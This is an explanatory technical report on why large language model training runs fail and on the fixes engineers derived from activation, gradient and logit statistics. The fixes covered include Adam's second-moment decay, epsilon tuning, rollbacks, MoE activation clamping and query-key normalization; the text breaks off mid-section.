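# Training stability fixes derived from inspecting activation and logit statistics

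## What can be measured inside a model while it trains

Training stability fixes are changes to a neural network's architecture, loss function or optimizer that keep a training run from failing partway. When a large language model's run fails, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, either jumps or creeps upward after a long decline. According to *No Second Run* (2026), an account of how one team trained a 30-billion-parameter language model, a single full-length run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over months, and most projects can afford only one.

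Engineers found several of the standard fixes in a similar way. They logged a few numbers from inside the network, noticed that one grew very large around the time training failed, and changed the network or the optimizer to prevent that growth. Inspecting these numbers later helped people run trained models with fewer bits per number. Understanding these episodes requires knowing the parts of the network, how a training step works, and roughly how computers round numbers.

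### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the token's hidden state, and a stack of layers modifies it step by step. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) represents the hidden states of a text as a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension. This layout helps distinguish extreme values that run down a whole column from those that occur at a single token. A model with 4,096 dimensions and 50 layers produces about 400 million hidden values for a text of 2,000 tokens, too many to inspect one by one.

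Each layer has two halves, attention and a feed-forward network. *Motif 3* (2026) is a technical report that describes a 314-billion-parameter open model with a normalization step before each half, which is a common order. This step is usually RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean. The output of either operation depends almost entirely on the incoming vector's direction, not its length. Most transformers then add the output of each half to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a large value that enters the hidden state early can persist through many layers.

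Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer runs many attention heads side by side, and a head multiplies every hidden state by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together give an attention logit, which Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, write as

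$$z_{ij} = \frac{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $\langle q_i, k_j \rangle$ is the dot product (the sum of the pairwise products of the entries) and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each vector. A dot product grows with the lengths of the two vectors and with how closely they align. The head then applies a softmax, which raises $e$ to each logit and divides by the sum to give positive attention weights that add up to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values.

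Softmax is very sensitive to scale. Logits of 1, 2 and 3 give weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, but logits of 10, 20 and 30 put 0.99995 of the weight on the last. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect, so 101, 102 and 103 give the same weights as 1, 2 and 3.

The feed-forward network works on each token separately, with matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function in between. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many such networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them; *Motif 3* picks eight of 384. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, sets out a common design. The router is a matrix with one row $\mathbf{w}_i$ per expert, and for a token with normalized hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ expert $i$ gets the score

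$$s_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x})$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experts with the highest scores process the token. Without a counterweight the routing becomes lopsided: a handful of experts receive most of the traffic, learn more from it, and so draw an even larger share. Most recent open models counter this with a bias on each expert's score. After every step the bias moves down a notch if the expert received more than its fair share of tokens and up a notch if it received less.

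The model's last layer, the LM head, is a matrix that turns the final hidden state into one output logit $y_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{y_i}/Z$ with $Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 32,101 tokens in the vocabulary used by Wortsman and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.4.

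### One training step

In each training step, the network computes the loss on a batch of text. A backward pass through the layers then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew. The optimizer uses the gradient to move every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Wortsman and colleagues trained each of their small models for 100,000 steps.

Most training recipes clip the gradient before each update. The training program computes the gradient's global norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries across the whole network. If the norm exceeds a threshold, commonly 1, the program scales the entire gradient down to that threshold. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of norm 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. Clipping is a simple example of the kind of fix this report covers, because it computes one number from the whole network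 and acts when that number is too large.

The optimizer in most of these episodes is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes as long the standard for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$, the first moment, and a running average of its square, the second moment:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

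Leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, the weight $\theta$ then changes by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\epsilon$, $10^{-8}$ by default, prevents division by zero. With the settings of Wortsman and colleagues, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the two averages cover roughly the last ten and twenty steps. Because of the division, the step no longer depends on the raw size of the gradient, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.1 and one with a steady gradient of 0.001 both move by about $\eta$ per step. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step.

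The learning rate follows a schedule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two MoE models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a typical one for the smaller model. The rate rises linearly to $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for most of the run, and falls to a tenth of that near the end. A higher rate trains the model faster until it destabilizes the run, and many of the fixes are useful because they raise the rate at which this happens.

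Several recent runs use Muon, a newer optimizer that Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024). Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts every entry separately. It keeps one running average $M$ of the gradient. $M$ stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon replaces $M = U\Sigma V^\mathsf{T}$ with approximately $UV^\mathsf{T}$, which sets all the factors to about one, so directions with a weak signal get as large a step as those with a strong one. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\mathsf{T}$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five according to *NorMuon* (2025). The overview *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) points out that Muon applies only to two-dimensional weight matrices, so AdamW is usually used for the other parameters.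 *DeepSeek-V4* uses AdamW for the embedding table, the LM head, the gains of the normalization layers and a few others.

Hernanz finds that the weight matrices of most leading open MoE models are now trained with Muon, although Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) provides decent evidence for the switch, because Muon matched or beat AdamW on MoE models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. But changing the optimizer also changes the network's internal statistics. On the smaller of two test models, Hernanz measured the gap between the largest and smallest router bias in the first MoE layer, which indicates how hard the layer is to balance. Averaged over three seeds, the gap was 0.084 under AdamW and 0.194 under Muon. The test models have 50 to 2,000 times fewer active parameters than the production models that prompted the experiment, so the size of the effect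 may not carry over.

### How finely a computer can represent a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that places the value within that scale. The 32-bit format FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 stored mantissa bits. BF16, by the account of *ZipCCL* (2026) the most common format in language-model training, keeps all 8 exponent bits and only 7 mantissa bits. Its values have the form

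$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times (1.\text{mantissa})$$

*A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) explained that BF16 is appealing because it covers the same range as FP32, so engineers can switch formats without retuning their settings. But BF16 is less precise. Its seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values is only 1/128 in the range from 1 to 2 but grows to 2 in the range from 256 to 512. Both 300.2 and 300.9 therefore round to 300. If those were the output logits of two candidate tokens, rounding would make the tokens equally probable, when one had been about twice as probable as the other.

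| Format | Bits | Gap between neighbours, from 1 to 2 | Gap between neighbours, from 256 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | about 0.0000001 | about 0.00003 |
| BF16 | 16 | about 0.008 | 2 |
| INT8 | 8 | largest value ÷ 127 | largest value ÷ 127 |

Rounding can also cancel an update entirely. If a weight of 1 should change by 0.0003, roughly the learning rate in the schedule above, the nearest BF16 value is still 1, so the weight stays the same. Mixed-precision training avoids this by storing activations and gradients in 16 bits but weights and optimizer state in 32. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) tested training entirely in 16 bits and found that the standard version was less accurate than 32-bit training, and that rounding to the nearest value was a major cause.

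INT8 has no exponent and represents only whole numbers. The simplest scheme, absmax quantization, multiplies a whole block of values by 127 divided by the largest magnitude among them, then rounds to integers between −127 and 127. The largest magnitude therefore sets a single gap between representable values for the whole block. If the values lie between −3 and 3, the gap is about 0.024. Adding one value of 60 widens it to 0.47, and everything smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude rounds to zero. Dettmers and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of using a single scale for a whole matrix.

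### Three depths of inspection

The least detailed way to monitor training is to watch only the loss. Wortsman and colleagues did this when they trained the same small models at seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and plotted the final loss against the rate. A sharp rise in the curve marks the learning rates at which training failed. Engineers can adjust the learning rate, but the plot doesn't show which part of the network went wrong.

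Engineers can also log summary statistics from inside the model. These are single numbers, such as a maximum, a norm or an entropy, that compress many internal values without showing what those values represent. In the same study, Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer and found that it had grown very large in runs that diverged. This narrows the search for the cause from the whole network to one operation. But a head that reads 2,000 tokens computes about two million attention logits, and the maximum keeps only one of them, with no record of which words it linked or why.

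Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace which weights compute what. Researchers at Anthropic, for instance, worked out how small transformers continue a repeated phrase. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier in a text and "Ada" has just appeared again. One attention head has already written into each token's hidden state which token came before it. A head in a later layer matches the current "Ada" against those records, attends to "Lovelace", and raises that token's output logit. This kind of explanation identifies what the matching is for and which query and key weights carry it out.

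The fixes covered here all belong to the middle depth. Each came from inspecting the largest attention logit, the size of the softmax normalizer $Z$, the norm of a gradient or the largest entry in a hidden state, and each either limits that quantity or works around it.

Choosing which statistic to log still takes judgement. In *No Second Run*, AI agents scanned a pilot run for MaxVio, the busiest expert's load as a multiple of its fair share, minus one. MaxVio looked normal for the model as a whole, but the per-layer values showed that two layers were badly unbalanced. By three trillion tokens, layer 15's MaxVio had passed 14, meaning one expert was receiving more than fifteen times its share. The agents searched over 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings and traced the problem to a change in the balancing penalty and its interaction with the optimizer. After the team revised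 several settings, layer 15's MaxVio was about 5 at the same point in the main run, though the imbalance later grew again. Because the settings changed together, it is unclear which one helped most. The diagnosis, as described, relied on load figures, code and configuration, and included no account of what the experts in layer 15 compute.

Some argue that an AI could not improve itself far without understanding its own weights. These fixes are a good test case because the people who developed them looked inside the network, but not deeply. If crude statistics were enough to get training past its worst failures, then a system could improve a fair amount without knowing what its weights represent. If the fixes only postponed the trouble, or if each new one had to wait for a proper explanation of the last, the argument holds up better. Practice has run ahead of theory in places. For example,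 *DeepSeek-V4* describes two techniques that kept its training stable and leaves open why they work.

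## Diagnosing loss spikes from gradients, optimizer state and activations

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Many spikes fade within a few steps, but some damage the model unless engineers return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state saved earlier in the run. The best-known early case is the 2022 training run of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports roughly 20 spikes in that run, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens.

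Nobody had explained the spikes at the time, so Google's engineers worked around them. They restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, after which the spike did not recur. The skipped batches covered the data used just before and during the spike. Meta's OPT team had similar trouble and lowered the learning rate before restarting.

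### What PaLM's replay test ruled out

PaLM's loss spikes did not recur when its engineers ran the skipped batches through the model again with different weights and optimizer state. They were testing whether bad data had caused the spikes, since a corrupted file or a long string of repeated characters could plausibly produce a huge gradient.

So the batches alone did not cause the spikes. A batch could still set one off when the weights and the optimizer's running averages happen to be in a vulnerable state, which is how Molybog and colleagues interpret the result. Filtering the text more strictly would therefore probably not have solved the problem, and the state of the training run was worth examining.

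Molybog and colleagues at Meta then tried to reproduce the spikes with different hardware, code and data. They also changed the architecture, including the activation function and how the model encodes token positions. They trained models of 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The largest had prominent spikes, though its loss recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps, and the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate ones. The two smaller models had no explosive divergence. This helps explain why spikes were hard to study, since experiments on small models may not show them.

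The team blamed Adam, the only element they could find in every large training run up to then. (PaLM used a modified version of Adafactor, a close relative that also divides by a running average of squared gradients.) Adam's presence in all the runs they considered is fairly weak evidence, because it left them no runs without Adam for comparison. They acknowledged that confirming or refuting the idea would require training a similar model with a different optimizer, such as plain stochastic gradient descent.

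### Measuring spikes and rolling back

Teams now detect spikes automatically. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a 70-billion-parameter open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, defines a spike by how far the loss rises above its recent level. For the loss $y_t$ at step $t$, the score is

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window of about 1% of the run, or about 12,500 steps. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a loss in the window and the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A few enormous losses hardly move a median, so one spike doesn't hide the next. The team flags any step with a score above 5.

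*K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same score to six newer models from the same university, the largest being an MoE model with 375 billion parameters. An episode starts when the score rises above 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example from the largest model, the loss jumped to 1.07 when the running median was 0.89, and the score was about 15. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by that score gives a denominator of about 0.012. At that noise level, any loss above roughly 0.95 counts as a spike. This spike lasted one step, and training continued unaffected.

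A much worse spike in the same model began at step 84,114. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When the team resumed training from step 82,001, the loss did not spike again over the same steps.

In the *K2-V2* run, engineers rolled back training for wide spikes but not narrow ones, because they had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt downstream performance. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, a monitor checked recent losses every 30 minutes and triggered a restart when ten consecutive steps all had losses above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. These thresholds were fixed loss values rather than z-scores, so the team had to retune them whenever the normal range of the loss shifted.

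The spike counts in *K2-Horizon* are uneven across models. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the normal interval between checkpoints. Discarded branches are stretches of training that the team abandoned when it rolled back. If the model spikes again when it replays the same steps, those steps are counted again.

| Model | Training steps | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
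|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B MoE | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B MoE, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B MoE, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The largest model needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase, compared with 1.2 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model also needed more rollbacks than the 32-billion one, so size isn't the only factor. Most spikes in the largest model were short, with half of the phase-1 episodes in its final history lasting four steps or fewer. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

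The timing of spikes also changed between the two generations. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, the closest match in architecture, only 52% did. The team suspects the learning rate, which fell gradually in the older run but stayed at its peak throughout the newer one. The 0.9-billion-parameter model fits this explanation, because its learning rate fell and 91% of its spikes came early. This remains a hypothesis, since the runs also differed in size and data.

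Rolling back doesn't always work on the first attempt. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and failed again at nearly the same place. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the model got past the point where it had been failing. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500, but it got past these spikes only after the engineers went back to step 200,000.

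If the replays used the same batches in the same order, as the term suggests, this is a more detailed version of PaLM's result. The model trained through the same text without trouble when it started from step 196,000, but usually failed when it started from the old checkpoint at step 199,500. Something in that checkpoint had probably gone wrong before it showed in the loss. The team deliberately let the monitor resume repeatedly from one checkpoint, because repeated failures at the same step suggest a problem with the checkpoint itself.

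### The gradient norm gives little warning

The gradient's global norm is an obvious candidate for predicting loss spikes, since training programs already compute it for clipping. *K2-Horizon* tested it by modelling the probability that a spike begins at a given step as a function of the gradient norm over the preceding steps. The model also controlled for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had spiked lately.

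The gradient norm was clearly associated with a spike only over the ten steps before it. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Between 11 and 100 steps before a spike, the norm had no measurable predictive value. The team doesn't treat the ten-step signal as an independent warning, because the rising gradient may already be part of the spike.

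Gradient clipping did not prevent the spikes either. The gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold of 1 on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. Clipping limits the gradient that enters Adam, but Adam divides by the square root of its second moment, so a small gradient can still produce a large update if the second moment is small enough.

### How Adam can cause a spike

The most developed explanation concerns this division. It starts from a simple fact about gradient descent, which moves a weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. Suppose the loss depends on one weight $\theta$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step gives

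$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

When $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, each step moves the weight closer to the minimum at zero. Above 2, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With $\eta\lambda = 2.1$, for example, the weight is 2.6 times as far from the minimum after ten steps as it started. So gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below $2/\lambda$.

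Because Adam divides each update by the square root of the second moment $v_t$, the ratio $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ takes the place of the learning rate, and it can grow even when $\eta$ is fixed. The first moment, with coefficient $\beta_1$, makes the process more tolerant. It raises the limit from $2/\lambda$ to

$$\frac{2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

which is $38/\lambda$ for the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

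Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on the function $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, whose curvature is always 1. At each of several learning rates, the loss fell steadily, then began to spike when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38. Plain gradient descent converged smoothly on the same function. This is good evidence that Adam can produce spikes even when the curvature of the loss is constant.

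The ratio grows because $v_t$ shrinks. As the model learns, the gradients for some weights become very small and contribute almost nothing to $v_t$, so $v_t \approx \beta_2 v_{t-1}$. With Adam's default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, 1,000 steps of this cut $v_t$ to $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ of its former value. Since Adam divides by the square root of $v_t$, the effective step size grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.37}$, or about 1.65. After 5,000 steps it would be about 12 times its original size.

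Once the effective step passes the limit, the weight overshoots and the gradients grow. A larger gradient should raise $v_t$ and bring the step back down, but a high $\beta_2$ delays this. Suppose $v_t$ is 1 and the next gradient is 10, so its square is 100. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the new average is 1.1 and the effective step falls by only 5%, whereas with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the average rises to 5.95 and the step falls by about 59%.

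The delay appeared in one of Bai and colleagues' one-weight experiments, which used $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The effective step crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradients began to rise, but $v_t$ kept decaying until step 845, when the gradients were large enough to reverse it. The loss started to recover only after that. When the researchers lowered $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.5, the average followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated slightly instead of spiking.

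### Does the explanation hold in real networks?

A network has many weights, and the curvature differs by direction. The loss can bend sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another, so exceeding the limit somewhere doesn't immediately raise the loss. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the current gradient $g$:

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat{H} g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

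The matrix $\hat{H}$ holds the curvatures rescaled to account for Adam's two running averages, so the limit for $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ is $2/\eta$. In a small two-layer network, the largest curvature in any direction exceeded this limit at ten points in training, but the loss spiked at only seven of them, each time when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit.

The researchers then trained an eight-layer transformer language model with about 10 million parameters on 900,000 synthetic sequences, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and saw seven spikes. Before each one, the second-moment estimates for the embeddings and the value matrices shrank by a factor of about 0.999 per step, as the theory predicts when gradients contribute almost nothing. Because random batches made $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ noisy, the researchers took its minimum over three neighbouring steps. This minimum crossed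 the limit at all seven spikes and at no other time. But the three steps include the next one, so the measure is better at explaining a spike than at warning of one. Retraining with $\beta_2 = 0.9$ reduced the spikes.

Their largest test was a 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which had several spikes at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and fewer at lower values. They also found that the gradients in certain layers became very small shortly before one representative spike. Molybog and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in the early layers of their models. This may explain why the gradient norm was such a poor predictor for *K2-Horizon*, because a norm taken over the whole network can stay almost constant while the gradients of a few layers collapse.

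Molybog and colleagues examined the distribution of Adam's updates within a layer. In healthy training, successive gradients for a weight are largely independent, and the updates form a bell curve around zero. The noise mostly cancels in Adam's average, so with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ a typical update is about a quarter of the learning rate. If the gradients for a weight all point the same way for many steps, nothing cancels and the update approaches the full learning rate. The team argues that Adam can then take unusually large steps that are almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss.

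The second-moment explanation is persuasive for small models, but it is uncertain how well it applies to large ones. Bai and colleagues proved their results for one weight and a constant curvature, and rely on experiments for everything else. Most of their curvature measurements used the whole dataset, and the method takes a lot of compute well above 200 million parameters. They also accept that in large models the shape of the loss and the lag in $v_t$ probably act together.

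Wortsman and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which the curvature of the loss rose during training until it reached Adam's stability limit. With a large $\beta_2$, the loss spiked while the weights moved to a flatter region, whereas a small $\beta_2$ let Adam's averages adjust quickly enough to avoid spikes. Rising curvature and a shrinking $v_t$ therefore push the model toward the same limit, and lowering $\beta_2$ helps in both cases.

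Lowering $\beta_2$ from the default is probably worthwhile, but large runs have still spiked at 0.95. Molybog and colleagues used that value when their largest model spiked, and every model in *K2-Horizon* used it too. At that setting, $v_t$ responds faster to a large gradient but also decays faster, falling to 36% of its value after 20 steps of vanishing gradients.

A lagging average can also cause spikes when engineers change the training settings. *COPUS* reports short loss spikes when the batch size increases, because the learning rate rises with it while Adam's average still reflects earlier gradients. The loss recovered within a few steps, once the average caught up.

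### When Adam's updates become too small

Adam's constant $\epsilon$ limits this process. The optimizer divides by $\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon$, so the effective step can never exceed $\eta/\epsilon$, however small $v_t$ becomes. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 0.1 when the spike began.

But a large $\epsilon$ has a drawback, which Wortsman and colleagues found by tracking gradient size across models. The root mean square of the gradient in the first feed-forward layer fell as the number of parameters or the learning rate increased. At the largest size and highest learning rate they tested, it was about $10^{-8}$, the default value of $\epsilon$.

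At that point $\epsilon$ distorts the update. If $\sqrt{v_t}$ and $\epsilon$ are both $10^{-8}$, the denominator doubles and the update is half its intended size. If $\sqrt{v_t}$ falls to $10^{-9}$, the update is one eleventh of its intended size. The layer then learns very slowly, even though its gradients may still point in a useful direction.

Wortsman and colleagues tested different values of $\epsilon$ on a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.3. Lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss and lessened a collapse in the gradients. Raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. The benefit may be smaller in practice because the learning rate was far higher than in a normal production run (the largest *K2-Horizon* model used 0.00014), but they expect the benefit to grow with model size.

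A proposed explanation for the trend is that the hidden state entering the final normalization layer can grow in larger models and at higher learning rates. That layer divides by the size of its input, so the gradient passing back through it shrinks as the input grows. If the hidden state becomes ten times as large, everything before the final normalization receives a gradient one tenth as large.

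This case is unusual because the researchers found the problem by following a trend, before it had ruined a large run. They compared the size of the gradient with the optimizer constant $\epsilon$, saw that the two would soon be about equal, and lowered $\epsilon$. A summary statistic can therefore lead to a simple fix without any knowledge of what a layer has learned. *DeepSeek-V4* lists an even smaller $\epsilon$ of $10^{-20}$ for the parameters trained with AdamW.

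### Limiting activations directly

Other fixes limit the values that pass through the network without changing the optimizer. *K2-Horizon* modifies RMSNorm, which keeps the average size of a vector's entries constant but lets a single entry become large. In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, one entry can reach 64 (the square root of 4,096) if all the others are close to zero. This limit rises as models get wider. *K2-Horizon* therefore splits the vector into groups and normalizes each one separately. With four groups of 1,024 dimensions, no entry can exceed 32 before the learned gain is applied.

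The team credits this change with much better stability in four of its models, but the rollback counts are inconclusive. The largest model, which did not use groups, was the least stable, but it was also ten times the size of the next largest. The 7-billion-parameter model used four groups and still needed 43 rollbacks.

DeepSeek encountered loss spikes while training the two MoE models in *DeepSeek-V4*, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Simple rollbacks restored the run temporarily, but the spikes returned. The engineers then found that the spikes consistently occurred together with outliers, or extreme activation values, in the MoE layers. The routing of tokens to experts appeared to make these outliers worse.

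DeepSeek describes this as a vicious cycle but does not specify the details. One plausible explanation is that an extreme value changes a token's hidden state, which changes the router's scores and sends the token to different experts. Training on the new assignments then changes the experts and the router again, and may produce still larger values. The team tried one fix to interrupt the cycle and another to limit the extreme values.

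To interrupt the cycle, it developed anticipatory routing, in which the current version of the network computes a token's hidden state but an older version chooses its experts. Normally the same version does both. Suppose the delay is five steps. At step 100, the training program fetches the batch for step 105, runs it through the current network and stores the chosen experts. At step 105, the updated network does the computation but sends each token to the stored experts. A sudden change in the weights therefore can't alter the routing until several steps later.

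The extra pass through the network adds about 20% to the training time while the method is active. DeepSeek therefore uses anticipatory routing only after an automatic detector finds a loss spike. The program then rolls back a short distance, trains with anticipatory routing for a period and returns to normal training. If the method were active for 5% of a run, it would add about 1% to the total time. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overall overhead as negligible and reports no loss in model performance.

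To limit the extreme values, DeepSeek clamped the activations inside SwiGLU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks. SwiGLU computes a linear component and a gate from its input and multiplies them entry by entry, so two moderately large values can produce a very large one. For example, a linear value of 60 and a gate value of 40 give about 2,400. DeepSeek restricted the linear component to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the gate at 10, which reduces that product to about 100. It used the clamp throughout the training of both models and found that clamping removed the outliers and made training considerably more stable, again without hurting performance.

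DeepSeek's engineers saw spikes and outliers together, suppressed the outliers with these measures, and finished training on more than 32 trillion tokens. The outliers therefore probably contributed to the spikes, but this result doesn't show how much each measure helped. DeepSeek says that a full theoretical understanding of the mechanisms remains an open question.

The second-moment explanation for Adam's loss spikes can't easily explain DeepSeek's. DeepSeek trained most of its parameters with Muon, which keeps no running average of squared gradients, so those weight matrices had no such average to decay. The mechanism could still have affected the parameters trained with AdamW. But spikes in a model trained mostly with Muon weaken the earlier suspicion that Adam was the common cause. Spikes more likely have several causes, and training can also fail because attention logits grow or output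 logits drift.

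## Attention logit growth and query-key normalization

Attention logits can grow until a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Training often fails soon afterwards, usually through slow divergence, in which the loss rises gradually and doesn't recover. The standard fix is query-key normalization, or QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before the head takes their dot product. Researchers first proposed it for a different purpose, three years before it became known for stabilizing large models.

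### From translation to a 22-billion-parameter vision model

In *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) wanted to improve machine translation for languages with little training data. They were worried about saturation, where the softmax gives almost all the weight to one token. Attention scores are dot products, which have no upper limit, and the team suspected that small relative differences between large scores were leaving useful tokens with almost no weight. In their example, scores of 760, 752 and 750 differ by only about 1%, but the softmax depends on the absolute differences, so the first token gets 0.9996 of the weight.

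Their method divides each query and key by its length, which turns the dot product into the cosine of the angle between them. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and this range is too narrow for a softmax. Even if one token had a cosine of 1 and 99 others had −1, the first would get only 7% of the weight. Henry and colleagues therefore multiply the cosine by a learned number $g$:

$$z_{ij} = g\,\frac{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert}$$

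"Query-Key Normalization for Transformers" initializes the learned scale $g$ at $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. For $L = 72$, this is about 12.3.

Translation quality improved on all five language pairs, by an average of 0.928 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. Galician to English, which had only 10,000 training examples, gained 2.2 points, and the other four pairs gained between 0.45 and 0.68. Henry and colleagues also replaced another normalization layer in this comparison, so QK-norm may not account for all of the improvement. They had a plausible explanation but left open exactly where the method helps and why.

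Query-key normalization became important for stability in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The largest dense vision transformer had 4 billion parameters before *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023). During that work, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps in models with around 8 billion parameters. The paper traces this to extremely large attention logits, which made the attention weights almost one-hot, with nearly all the weight on one token.

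"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" applied LayerNorm to the queries and keys, an approach it credits to Justin Gilmer and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter model trained normally with the normalization and diverged without it. The 22-billion-parameter model trained for 177,000 steps, and a linear classifier using its features reached 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The 8-billion-parameter comparison is better evidence for the normalization, because the larger model also included other architectural changes.

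Attention logit growth also affects much smaller models. *QUEST* (2026) tracked the largest logits in ViT-Base, a vision transformer, and found that they rose rapidly before training crashed at around 20,000 iterations.

### How large logits damage a head

The attention logit for a query $q$ and key $k$ can be written in terms of their lengths and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$z = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

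If both vectors double in length, the logit becomes four times as large even though neither vector has changed direction.

Suppose a head chooses between two keys with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$. The first key's weight is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)})$. If $z_1$ changes slightly, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_1} = p(1-p)$$

The gradient that reaches the query and keys through the attention weights contains this factor. In the table, the logits start at 2 and 1, and the lengths of the query and both keys then double twice.

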